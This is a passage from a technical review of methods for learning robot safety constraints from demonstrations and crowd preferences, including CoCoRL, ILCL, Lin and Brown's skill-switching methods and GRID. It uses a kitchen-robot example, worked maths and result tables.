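Kim and colleagues' method requires knowing each demonstrator's reward, which real users seldom supply. Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), does not. It assumes that every demonstration is safe and infers what else must then be safe, without having to explain why a demonstrator avoided something.

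The developer chooses features to count, such as the seconds a robot spends carrying a tall stack. Let f(π) be the list of average counts under policy π, and suppose the safety cost is linear in those counts, so that π is safe when w·f(π) ≤ δ. The learner knows neither the weights w nor the limit δ. Take safe demonstrations with counts f_1 to f_n and mix them in shares a_1 to a_n, which are zero or more and add up to 1. Then:

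w·(a_1·f_1 + … + a_n·f_n) = a_1·(w·f_1) + … + a_n·(w·f_n)

≤ a_1·δ + … + a_n·δ = δ

Any mixture of safe demonstrations is therefore safe. If there are several constraints, the same argument applies to each. The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. CoCoRL lets the robot maximise any new reward as long as the robot's average counts stay inside the hull.

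Suppose the two features are seconds per job spent carrying a tall stack and seconds per job spent moving fast near people. Three users average (2, 8), (8, 2) and (2, 2). The convex hull of these points is the triangle where both values are at least 2 and their sum is at most 10. The true rule, which the robot doesn't know, is that the sum must not exceed 12. The table shows how CoCoRL would classify four ways of putting the shopping away.

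| Tall stack, fast movement (seconds) | Safe under the true rule? | Permitted by CoCoRL? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | Yes | Yes, as an equal mixture of the first two users |
| 6, 5 | Yes | No |
| 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| 9, 9 | No | No |

The limit applies to averages, so a policy that averages 5 seconds with a tall stack might spend 50 seconds on one job in ten and none on the other nine. If costs can't be negative and δ is zero, the limit also holds on every job, because an average of zero means the robot never incurs any cost.

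Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in grid worlds, including some where moves had random outcomes, and in a driving simulation with several constraints. CoCoRL learned constraints that led to safe driving. Alternatives based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, often performed poorly and produced unsafe policies. Lindner and colleagues also report that the learned constraints transferred safely to different tasks and environments.

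### What stays forbidden

To guarantee safety, CoCoRL forbids everything outside the hull. It rejects the robot with counts of (0, 0), which never lifts a tall stack and never rushes past anyone, because that robot is more careful than any demonstrator. This looks absurd to a person who knows that both features are hazards, but CoCoRL doesn't have that information. The three demonstrations fit a rule requiring at least 2 seconds of each feature just as well as a rule limiting each. Every point outside a hull breaks some linear rule that all the demonstrators obey, so a method with no further information can't permit more and still guarantee safety.

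More varied demonstrators reduce the loss. Lindner and colleagues prove that with near-optimal demonstrations, the hull converges to the true safe set and the robot eventually gives up no reward, because people who pursue a goal as far as the rules allow end up at the corners of the safe set. In the kitchen, the corners are (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 12), and one user at each would reveal the whole region. Careful users make the learned rule narrower than the real one. The three users above all stay well inside the limit, so however many more like them the developer recruits, a sum of 11 remains off limits to the robot even though it is safe.

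Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes a robot replay what the experts did, which could be far from optimal on a new task. How much this matters depends on the features. The objection holds if they record every square the robot visits and every action it takes there, because a policy inside the hull can then only recombine what the demonstrators did. With a few broad features, very different behaviours can have the same feature values. In the driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues built the hull from four hand-picked features, all measuring hazards. These features need not record where the car is going, which helps explain how the safe set could carry over to driving straight ahead.

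Someone has to know what the hazards are before picking four of them, which is reasonable for a car. In the kitchen, though, a developer who lists "plates broken" as a feature has already supplied much of what the demonstrations were meant to teach. Leaving that feature out is worse than being over-cautious, because if the true cost depends on something the features don't capture, the proof no longer applies and a policy inside the hull may be unsafe.

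Other methods let the developer decide how cautious to be. Liu and colleagues describe one that takes a desired confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The developer can also use it to determine when there are enough demonstrations. In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros look for a policy that makes the demonstrated trajectories likely, while balancing caution against high-reward trajectories that might contain unsafe steps.

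### Rules about order

Costs assigned to single moments are as poorly suited to rules about the order of events as they are to duties with deadlines. One such rule is that nobody should put a dish towel on the hob until the hob has cooled. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules of this kind in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually".

They keep the two-player game of Kim and colleagues but change both players. The constraint player is now a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters a population of formulas and keeps the best. A formula's score is the share of the robot's earlier runs that it rejects, or zero if it rejects any demonstration. Longer formulas lose points. The policy player adds a marker to the robot's state that tracks how much of the formula the robot has fulfilled so far, which lets ordinary training methods handle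 the rule.

In one simulated task, the rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue regions until coming within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a formula with almost the same structure and distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Of the runs that obeyed the learned formula, 1.3% broke the true rule. That figure was 18.5% when the rule was to visit red, green and blue regions in that order.

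These percentages reflect the learned formula's accuracy more than the robot's behavior, because they exclude runs in which the robot also broke the learned formula. When all runs are included, the violation rate reached 32.5% in the first task even in the training environments, and 63.3% in new environments for inserting a peg into a tilted hole. A run counts as a violation if the robot breaks a rule at any point, and Cho and colleagues found that most violations in the peg task were slight. They also tested the method of Kim and colleagues with the same features. It earned high rewards in the peg task and a surface-wiping task, but largely by ignoring the rules, which it could not express.

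### What the developer has to supply

Each method gets its constraint partly from the demonstrations and partly from what the developer provides.

| Method | Demonstrators' rewards | Dynamics | Form of the constraint | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Known | Known | Safe and unsafe regions of the state space | Safe, and optimal or short of it by a known amount |
| Kim and colleagues | Known | Unknown, but the robot must be able to practise | A set of candidates that includes the true constraint | Safe on average, not necessarily optimal |
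| Lindner and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Linear in features that the developer picks | Safe, and near-optimal if the hull is to fill the safe set |
| Cho and colleagues | Known | Unknown, but the robot must be able to practise | A logical formula about chosen measurements | Obey the rule in every demonstration |

In their survey, Liu and colleagues class both CoCoRL and the method of Kim and colleagues as suited to deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result. This is too narrow for CoCoRL, which was tested in grids where an action's result could vary. Most methods in the survey assume known rewards because, as Chou and colleagues had already pointed out, a detour may reflect either a rule or the demonstrator's own goal.

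Some methods in the survey still try to learn the reward and the constraint together by adding assumptions. One restricts both to linear forms, which makes the constraint unique for any given reward. Another, transferable constraint learning, lets the developer choose features that describe the task, explains as much of the behaviour as possible with those features, and treats the remainder as the constraint. This resembles the split between r_user and r_share, with the developer deciding by hand what belongs to the task. Any personal taste that the task features don't capture, such as a preference for the route past the window, ends up in the constraint.

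All four methods in the table also assume that the demonstrators share one constraint. If they don't, the most permissive demonstrator sets the limit, both in CoCoRL and in the algorithm of Kim and colleagues. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that first groups the trajectories by the type of person who seems to have produced them, then learns a separate constraint for each type. This suits a road with both cautious and reckless drivers. But the method groups people by their behaviour, which also depends on their goals, so it could separate users who follow the same rule but have different jobs. Each group would then have data from only one job, and the learner would again ban whatever that job did not require.

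## Can shared safety criteria be learned from a crowd's preferences?

In simulations, shared safety criteria can be learned from a crowd's preferences as long as users put safety ahead of their own goals. Lin and Brown trained robots on comparisons from simulated users with different goals, then gave the robots new goals. These robots had a safety cost about 97% lower than robots trained on the new goals alone. The learner had less information than most of the demonstration methods need. It received no information about users' goals, no list of hazards, and no clips labelled as safe or unsafe.

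### What the learner sees

The comparisons come in sets of 16. The learner knows that the choices in a set reflect the same goal (the hidden context z), but it doesn't know what that goal is. As in the first section, all users share a penalty K for each unsafe act, and the new task's reward r_new ignores safety.

The obvious approach is to pool all the comparisons, fit one Bradley–Terry reward r̂ to them, and add it to the new task's reward:

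training reward = (1 − ω)·r_new + ω·r̂

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Whether this works depends on what r̂ contains, which depends on how the Bradley–Terry model combines the preferences of people who disagree.

### Pooled preferences become a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that dates from the 18th century:

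BC(a) = average over all options b of P(a random user prefers a to b)

The average includes the option's comparison with itself, which counts as one half. The proof uses the fact that training raises an option's score if the option wins more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers the score if it wins fewer. Training therefore settles when predicted and actual wins match for every option, apart from a small correction for a penalty on very large scores. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an option with more actual wins ends up with a higher score.

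Suppose the pool contains four clips of the kitchen robot. It serves food in two of them and sweeps the floor in the other two, and it breaks a plate in one serving clip and one sweeping clip. Every user ranks both clips with intact plates above both clips with a broken one. When two clips have the same plate outcome, users who want food served prefer the serving clip, and users who want the floor swept prefer the sweeping clip. The table gives the Borda counts for two crowds.

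| Clip | Equal numbers of each user | Ten who want food for each who wants sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| Serves food, plates intact | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Sweeps floor, plates intact | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Serves food, breaks a plate | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sweeps floor, breaks a plate | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The intact clips rank higher in both crowds, so pooling preserves the shared norm. In the lopsided crowd, however, the reward also favours serving food, which does not help a robot whose task is to put the shopping away.

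A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. Option A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But because 90% of people prefer B to C, B has a Borda count of 0.60 and A has 0.57, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

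They also describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A reward fitted to users' choices would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though the students who need them would lose far more than the others would gain. Fitting a reward this way could also weaken a safety norm that protects only a few people from serious harm.

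Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 40% of the kitchen crowd want food served and everyone answers honestly, the intact sweeping clip ranks first. If the food group instead claims to prefer even the broken-plate clips to intact sweeping, the intact serving clip ranks first. If a group of more than 60% used the same tactic, the fitted reward would rank serving food with a broken plate above sweeping with none, and a learner could lose the norm against breaking plates even though everyone in the crowd holds it.

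### When safe runs always come out ahead

As the first section mentioned, Lin and Brown guarantee that the norm survives honest pooling if the penalty is large enough. To see why, let L be the number of steps in a run, and R the largest amount, positive or negative, that a user's own goal can contribute in one step. The goal rewards of two runs can then differ by at most 2LR. An unsafe run loses at least K, so every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one if:

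K > 2·L·R

A safe run then beats any unsafe run and everything that unsafe run beats, so its Borda count is higher. A reward fitted to unlimited data therefore ranks all safe runs above all unsafe ones. Increasing K further doesn't change this, because only the order of the runs matters.

Their own experiments did not meet this condition. If R is 1, K must exceed 32 for a clip of 16 steps and 128 for a clip of 64 steps. They set K to 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the agents that generated their data to explore.

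The condition is stricter than most comparisons need. In Run, one of their environments, the robot earns between 0 and 1 per step for keeping to a target speed, and clips last 64 steps, so the goal rewards of two clips can differ by at most 64. Seven unsafe steps always outweigh that difference, but a user could still prefer a clip with one or two unsafe steps to a safe clip at the wrong speed. The simulated users therefore didn't fully share the consensus that the theorem assumes.

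The proof also assumes that the reward model can give any run any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models have sparse data and a limited form, so they match the Borda count only approximately. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it with the Bradley–Terry model can rank one option below another that everyone likes less. This can happen even when a weighted sum describes each person's ranking perfectly, so that copying any one person's ranking would have respected the unanimous preference.

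More flexible formulas don't necessarily solve the problem. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, cite a proof that polynomial rewards of limited degree can fail in the same way. The same work showed that unanimous preferences are preserved if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly.

These results matter for robots because their reward models usually score each step and add up the scores. The total is then a weighted sum of how often each state–action pair occurs, so some combinations of scores for whole runs are impossible. Even if everyone prefers runs that leave the plates intact, a fitted reward may therefore not rank those runs first, though the rewards that Lin and Brown fitted did score safe behaviour higher than unsafe behaviour.

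### How a majority's goal gets in

A second theorem concerns crowds in which one group supplies most of the data. Let T be the number of runs in the pool and p the group's share of the comparisons. Take two runs whose order users dispute, and let N be the number of runs that the group ranks between them. The group's votes separate the two runs by at least N + 1 wins, one for each run in between and one for the direct comparison. Everyone else's votes can separate them by at most T − 1 wins in the other direction. The group prevails if:

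p·(N + 1) > (1 − p)·(T − 1), which is the same as p > (T − 1) / (T + N)

If this holds for every disputed pair, the fitted reward ranks all the runs exactly as the group does. Lin and Brown use this theorem to explain why imbalanced data cause trouble, but the theorem covers only extreme cases. When N is 0, the group needs more than 99% of the data if there are 100 runs, and more than 99.9% if there are 1,000.

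If users disagree about anything, they disagree about at least one pair of neighbours in the group's ranking (N = 0), because agreeing on every such pair would mean agreeing on the whole ranking. The threshold is therefore always close to 100% for a large pool of runs.

In their experiment, a majority with about 91% of the data was enough to bias the reward, probably because the two groups wanted nearly opposite things. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, one group wanted the robot to run forwards and the other backwards. If two groups rank the safe runs in exactly opposite orders, their votes cancel one for one, so any share above 50% decides the order. A tighter bound in their appendix, for users who are never indifferent between two runs, gives the same 50% in this case.

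Even a small bonus for the majority's goal can distract the robot, so a majority can cause harm without dictating the whole ranking. Suppose r̂ gives the shopping robot 2 points for keeping a plate intact and 1 point for going to the dining table. Under r_new, breaking the plate saves time worth 3 points, and going to the table loses 1 point. The robot spares the plate only if 2ω > 3(1 − ω), which requires ω > 0.6. It keeps to the shopping only if 1 − ω > ω, which requires ω < 0.5, so no weight achieves both.

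### Choosing among skills instead of adding rewards

Lin and Brown therefore stopped trying to extract the shared part of the reward. Their robot learns how to behave for each kind of user and solves the new task by switching among those behaviours, which they call skills. Training has three steps:

1. An encoder network reads a set of 16 comparisons and summarises it as four numbers, z′, which stand in for the hidden context. A reward model that takes z′ as an input learns to predict the choices in the set. Training also keeps the values of z′ close to a standard distribution, called the prior.
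2. A low-level policy learns to choose an action from the current state and z′. Each value of z′ thus gives one skill.
3. A high-level policy learns the new task by choosing a value of z′ at every step, while the low-level policy stays fixed. It maximises r_new and doesn't use r̂ at all.

They tested two ways to do the second step. Safe-VPL, which builds on variational preference learning, trains the low-level policy on recorded behaviour to maximise the reward for each z′. Safe-CPL uses contrastive preference learning, which makes the actions in preferred clips more probable than those in rejected clips. Safe-CPL doesn't need a separate reinforcement learning stage or any recorded behaviour beyond the clips.

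The high-level policy might pick a z′ unlike any user's, for which the low-level policy has learned nothing useful. Lin and Brown discourage this by adding a bonus for values that are common under the prior. They also keep each of the four numbers within three standard deviations of its average.

In the kitchen, the robot could carry groceries the way it learned to carry food, then approach the cupboard as it learned to do when clearing the table. It could not shove a stack of plates off the shelf unless one of its skills included that. The majority also has less influence, because minority users get their own skills even if they supply fewer comparisons.

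Like Lin and Brown's method, CoCoRL, which mixes safe demonstrations, confines the robot to recombinations of safe behaviour. CoCoRL limits averages of features that the developer has chosen, whereas Lin and Brown's method needs no such features and can switch skills in the middle of a run. Both methods can leave the robot unable to do a new task well. Lin and Brown assume that the skills are varied enough for the new task, but acknowledge that they may not be.

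### How good the skills have to be

The safety guarantee follows from the consensus. If every user prefers safe runs, that preference holds in any subset of their comparisons, so the reward for every z′ ranks safe runs above unsafe ones even if the encoder confuses one user with another. A skill that is optimal for such a reward takes no unsafe action while a safe alternative exists. Switching among these skills is also safe, because this rule applies to each action separately and every action comes from a skill that follows it.

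Mixing up users mainly affects how well the skills match each user's goals. Suppose there are 100 runs to rank, and 10% of the comparisons used to learn a skill come from users with a different goal. Lin and Brown's guarantee then covers the order of two runs only if the intended user ranks them at least 12 places apart.

Real skills are never quite optimal. For these, they give an upper bound on the expected number of violations in a run:

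violations ≤ m·δ / K

Here m is the number of skill segments in the run, and δ is the largest amount by which any skill falls short of the best possible utility. With δ = 1 and K = 10, the bound is 0.1 for one segment and 5 for 50 segments. The high-level policy can switch skills at every step, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for long runs.

The bound can also be too low. In the shopping example from the first section, careful work scores 5, and careless work scores 8 but breaks a plate. With K = 20, careless work has a utility of −12, which is 17 below careful work. The bound is therefore 17/20 = 0.85 violations, but the robot breaks one plate. The proof leaves out the 3 points that the robot gained by being careless, and including them gives (17 + 3)/20 = 1.

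Each skill must also be optimal from any state in which it might take over. For example, the sweeping skill may never have been trained with a plate in the robot's hand. If the high-level policy switches to it while the robot is carrying one, the robot may drop the plate to pick up the broom. The guarantee assumes that the sweeping skill would have the robot put the plate down first.

### Six simulated tasks

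Lin and Brown tested the method in six environments. In Reach, a ball has to get to a target without entering any of six hazardous areas, whose positions change in every episode. In Run and Circle, a ball has to keep to a target speed without crossing walls, which don't physically block it. In the other three, simulated animals called Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah have to move as fast as possible in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit.

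Software compared the clips, using the true safety penalty and either two or four different goals. The researchers then used recorded data to train policies for a wider range of goals, without giving the policies the true safety penalty. The table shows averages over all six environments. A task reward of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 matches an oracle with access to the true safety penalty. A safety cost of 1 matches a policy trained only on the new task.

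| Training method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Pooled preference reward added, ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Reward from safety-only preferences added | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The safety-only method learned from comparisons that reflected only the safety penalty, and it did about as well as the oracle. Comparisons can therefore teach the rule quite accurately, and the harder part is separating it from users' goals. The two skill methods learned from data that did not separate them, yet came close to the oracle on both measures. In further tests that let the high-level policy practise in the environment, average reward rose to 0.95 for Safe-VPL and 0.93 for Safe-CPL, and both had a cost of 0.02.

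The averages combine very different results across environments. In Run and Circle, adding the pooled reward earned more than either skill method and had no safety cost. In HalfCheetah, it earned 0.44 with a safety cost of 0.107, while Safe-VPL earned 0.96 with a cost of 0.004.

Reach was the hardest environment for Safe-VPL, whose cost of 0.166 was more than four times the oracle's. Adding the pooled reward did better, at 0.101, and Safe-CPL did better still, at 0.069. Reach is also the only environment where the hazards move between episodes, so the robot can't rely on a fixed boundary or speed limit. A kitchen where people leave plates in different places is more like Reach than like the other five environments.

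A different weight ω might have improved the pooled reward's results. But a developer could find the best weight only by measuring safety on the new task, and a developer who could do that would have less need for the method. The skill methods partly share this problem, because for each environment Lin and Brown tuned a setting that controls how closely the policy imitates recorded actions.

### Lopsided crowds, noise and small sets

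When one goal supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, performance suffered much more with the pooled reward than with the skill methods. The table gives average results before and after this imbalance was introduced. The pooled reward's figures are averages over ten weights from 0.1 to 1.0, including some that performed badly, so the change in its results matters more than their level.

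| Method | Task reward, balanced → imbalanced | Safety cost, balanced → imbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward added | 1.07 → 0.93 | 0.35 → 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.02 → 0.04 |

With ω = 0.9, the pooled reward kept the robot safe on every new goal, but the robot scored well only on goals similar to the majority's. With ω = 0.1, the robot scored well but was often unsafe. Most of the increase in Safe-CPL's cost came from HalfCheetah, where the cost rose from 0.026 to 0.136.

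Lin and Brown also flipped some of the labels at random. In theory, this should do no harm if data are unlimited and the chance of a flip is below 50%. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks every difference between Borda counts by 40%, but the order stays the same. In the experiments, though, the safety cost rose as they flipped more labels, while the task reward hardly changed. This is probably because smaller differences are harder to learn from limited data.

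Using fewer comparison sets also harmed safety more than task performance, as did making each set smaller while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. A small set may contain no safe clip. If half of all clips show a breakage, this is true of one in four sets with a single comparison, but of almost no sets with 16. If a user's only comparison is between a clip with one broken plate and a clip with three, the encoder may treat breaking one plate as what this user wants, and the robot then learns it as a skill.

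Adding more users with different goals reduced performance only modestly. Whether users judged the same clips mattered more. In the main experiments, software labelled the same clips for every goal. When each goal had its own clips and the total number of comparisons stayed the same, Safe-VPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03, but Safe-CPL's rose about fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, though Lin and Brown call the degradation slight. In Reach, Safe-CPL's cost rose from 0.059 to 0.249. A developer who collects preferences from ordinary use would usually get different clips from each user, so the higher figure may be more realistic.

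Safe-VPL has an advantage in these comparisons because it learns from extra recorded behaviour. Without that data, its average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.88 and its cost doubled to 0.04.

### Choosing between replies about pets

Lin and Brown also tried the method on a very simple language task. An agent must choose between two replies to a request to talk about a kind of pet. The replies are about birds, dogs or cats, and the harmful ones end with an offensive or toxic statement. The training data contain 5,000 comparisons from two simulated users who always prefer a safe reply to a harmful one. One user supplies 80% of the comparisons, and the other supplies 20% and ranks the three kinds of reply in the opposite order.

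The new tasks reward the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B, regardless of harm. An agent trained only on the new reward scored 0.95 but chose a harmful reply in 24% of cases. Adding the pooled reward with ω = 0.25 reduced harmful choices only slightly, to 22%, with a score of 0.94. The skill method scored 0.75 and never chose a harmful reply.

A score of 0.75 is probably the best that a completely safe agent could achieve. Half of the test pairs contain two safe replies, and such an agent can get all of those right. In the other half, one reply is harmful and the agent has to choose the safe one. If harm is equally likely to appear in either reply, the safe one matches the task's ranking half the time, for a total of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

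The test was also easy because the two users rank the replies in exactly opposite orders. For any two safe replies, one of the users agrees with the new task, so the high-level policy only has to learn whose ranking to follow for each pair. If both users had preferred A to B, the policy would have had no skill for choosing B over A.

### When two safe skills make an unsafe run

The guarantee covers rules that forbid particular actions, such as breaking a plate. Lin and Brown call agreement on such a rule a hard-constraint consensus and describe two weaker kinds.

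In a high-cost consensus, users agree only on avoiding the worst unsafe acts. Suppose clips last 16 steps and R is 1, so the goal rewards of two clips can differ by at most 32. Everyone will reject an act with a penalty of 50, such as dropping a full stack of plates. A user in a hurry may accept an act with a penalty of 5, such as chipping a plate. The skills would therefore rule out dropping the stack but might include chipping a plate.

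In a threshold-based consensus, users share a cost function but accept different amounts of total cost in a run, so the most permissive user again sets the limit. In the formula, everyone gives the cost the same weight, and the accepted amounts differ because users have different goals. A user who gains more from haste will accept more cost.

Switching skills can break such a limit even when every skill respects it. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a total cost limit of 1:

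| Behaviour | Cost at step 1 | Cost at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First skill throughout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second skill throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First skill, then second | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the kitchen, everyone might accept one tall stack of plates per trip. The user who wants food served has the robot carry a tall stack to the table, and the user who wants the table cleared has it carry one back. A robot that switches from serving to clearing at the table would carry a tall stack each way, making two in one trip. With three skills that each incur their cost at a different step, the total cost could reach 3.

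Making the robot keep each skill for longer reduces the problem. If it keeps one skill for the whole run, it stays within the limit, but it can only repeat one of the old jobs and may never put the shopping away. Lin and Brown describe how to train with longer intervals between switches, but leave open how composing skills affects shared objectives in general.

The same problem affects rules about order and deadlines. Two skills might each ensure that the hob has cooled before the robot puts a towel on it, one by making the robot wait beside the hob and the other by making it start late. If the robot switches between them at the wrong moment, it may do neither and put the towel on a hot hob.

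### How far the new goals were from the old ones

The new goals overlapped with the goals used in the comparisons or lay between them. In HalfCheetah, they were the same two directions. In Ant and Swimmer, the comparisons covered four directions, and the 40 test directions included those four. In Run, the comparisons covered speeds of 0 and 5, and the new tasks used speeds from 0 to 5. In Reach, the comparisons used targets in the four corners of a square map, because a robot that can head for each corner can combine those movements to reach other places on the map. These tests don't show what would happen if the robot had to run at a speed of 8 or reach a target outside the square.

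The recorded behaviour was also unusually helpful. Lin and Brown generated it by training agents for each goal, first without the safety penalty and then with it, so the data contained plenty of competent, safe behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the safety rule can't train agents this way and would have to rely on existing recordings, which may not contain enough safe behaviour to learn from.

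Every simulated user had the same safety penalty, but human raters often disagree about what is safe. Lin and Brown acknowledge that a larger crowd is more likely to include people who break the rule, and that they don't know whether real preferences contain the shared structure they assumed. This would be hard to test because the true safety cost is unknown outside a simulation. They suggest asking people to compare the finished robot's behaviour, but the raters would have to judge its safety rather than how well it serves their own goals.

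## Is what users share the same as what is safe?

Lin and Brown's robot switches between whole behaviours, so nobody has to specify which part of a reward is shared. Methods that do extract a shared reward face two problems. First, as the broken-plate example in the first section showed, data on users' rewards can't determine which part is shared and which is specific to each user. Second, a shared reward may have nothing to do with safety.

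### Many splits of the same rewards

Suppose three users have rewards that depend on a single number x:

R1(x) = cos(x) + x

R2(x) = cos(x)

R3(x) = cos(x) − x

Most people would call cos(x) the shared part. But other splits give exactly the same three rewards:

| Shared part | User 1's own part | User 2's own part | User 3's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(x) | x | 0 | −x |
| cos(x) + x | 0 | −x | −2x |
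| 0 | cos(x) + x | cos(x) | cos(x) − x |

A learner can add any function h(s,a) to the shared reward and subtract it from every user's own reward without changing how well the rewards fit the data. The data determine only the differences between users, such as R1 − R2 = x.

If a robot carries the shared part to a new task whose own reward ignores x, the first split makes it settle on a value of x where the cosine peaks, the second makes it push x as high as it can, and the third gives it no reason to prefer one value of x over another.

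A developer could require the users' individual parts of the reward to average zero, which would make the shared reward cos(x) here. But the shared reward would then depend on which users took part. Without user 3, the same rule would give cos(x) + x/2.

### How GRID chooses

Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, used these three functions to test a method called General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID). It learns from records of which agent acted, in what state, with what action and for what reward. A general network sees the state and action and outputs a reward Rg. A specific network also sees a short list of numbers that stands for the agent, and outputs Rs. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

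- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between Rg + Rs and the agent's actual reward.
- The embedding loss measures how badly another network recovers the agent's numbers from the state, the action and the predicted reward. It ties those numbers to what is distinctive about the agent.
- The emphasis loss is −exp(Rg) / [exp(Rg) + exp(Rs)], which falls as the general reward rises above the specific one.

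All three splits in the table have a reconstruction loss of zero, so which one GRID learns depends on other factors, including the emphasis loss and the size of the specific network. In the cosine test, Chang and colleagues gave the specific network hidden layers of 4 units, compared with 1,024 for the general network. GRID then recovered the cosine plus a constant as the general reward, and a straight line for each agent.

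Enlarging the specific network to 1,024 units and dropping the emphasis loss made the general reward collapse to zero everywhere, and the specific network reproduced each agent's whole reward (third row of the table). With the emphasis loss restored but the specific network still large, traces of the cosine appeared in both parts. The agents' rewards were the same throughout, so the split came from the design as well as the data.

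Using the small network assumes that people's differences are simpler than what they have in common. That is plausible for household chores. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) argue that it is easy to check whether a robot has taken out the rubbish, but hard to specify everything it should do along the way, such as handling delicate objects carefully and closing cupboard doors. The assumption fits less well if users have complex private tastes and share one simple rule about plates.

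The leftover constant in the cosine test can also cause trouble, because Amin and colleagues' result that a constant is harmless doesn't carry over to runs that a robot can cut short. If the robot loses 0.5 points every second and 100 seconds remain, a crash that ends the run loses 10 points but avoids losing 50. Chang and colleagues therefore rescale the general reward to lie between −1 and 1 before training a policy on it. Rescaling doesn't address other choices of h, such as h = x.

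### Lava and lanes

The second test used an 8-by-8 grid based on a simplified version of Minecraft. One agent collected wood, one stone and one diamonds, and all three lost points for stepping on lava. GRID's general reward marked the lava squares as bad, and its specific parts contained the rewards for materials. Chang and colleagues judged this by looking at maps of the learned rewards. The layout of the world hardly changed between runs.

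In the third test, three simulated cars shared a four-lane motorway with other traffic. Each preferred a different lane (0, 1 or 2), and all three had the same rewards for driving fast and avoiding collisions. The researchers trained a "generalist" driver on GRID's general reward alone. They compared it with drivers trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the three cars' actions, and by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a single reward for all three. They then retrained each driver to prefer lane 3, which none of the three cars had preferred. The retraining rewarded only being in lane 3 and penalised straying from the driver's earlier policy, so any tendency to avoid collisions had to come from the earlier training.

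The return in the table depends on speed and collisions, and the last column gives time in lane 3 as a share of the longest possible run.

| Driver | Return before retraining | Steps before retraining | Return after | Steps after | Time in lane 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.7 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 37.9 | 35% |
| Behavioural cloning | 29.8 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 32.0 | 27% |
| AIRL | 28.8 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 19% |
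| Specialist in lane 0 | – | – | 34.0 | 34.9 | 30% |
| Trained from scratch for lane 3 | – | – | 22.1 | 23.7 | 23% |

GRID's driver lasted longer than the demonstrators, who averaged 33.0 steps. It also spread its time almost evenly across the lanes before retraining, whereas the two imitators drifted towards lane 1, in the middle of the demonstrators' preferences.

The comparison favours GRID somewhat, because GRID received every agent's reward while the imitators saw only behaviour. The specialist in lane 0 is a fairer comparison, because it had trained on the true rewards for speed and safety. After retraining, its return was within the margin of error of GRID's, although it did worse on the other two measures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to drive well under a true reward, rather than from separating the shared part.

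GRID's need for each agent's reward is also its main practical limitation. A simulator can supply these rewards, but household users can't. Chang and colleagues suggest inferring the rewards from behaviour first, and accept that the split may then be only as good as the inferred rewards. Such rewards can be poor even when the imitation is good. Glazer and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm on a single task, and it copied the expert's speed. But the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, and a new agent trained on that reward did not move at the right speed.

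Other methods separate the shared part from the task's part differently. Glazer and colleagues assume that the developer knows each task's reward, so whatever is left over must be shared. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) presents the transferable constraint learning described earlier, which makes the task's part as large as it can. GRID instead favours a large shared part. If three drivers all hurry, GRID would tend to count hurrying as shared, while Jang and colleagues' method would count it as part of the task, provided the developer had listed speed among the task's features.

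### Treating experts' differences as interventions

Invariance is another way to decide what belongs in the reward. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) starts with experts who all do the same task well but have different preferences, such as a favourite route. It treats each expert's preferences as an intervention, meaning an outside change to the process that produces the demonstrations. Whatever makes a step good for the task should then be the same for every expert.

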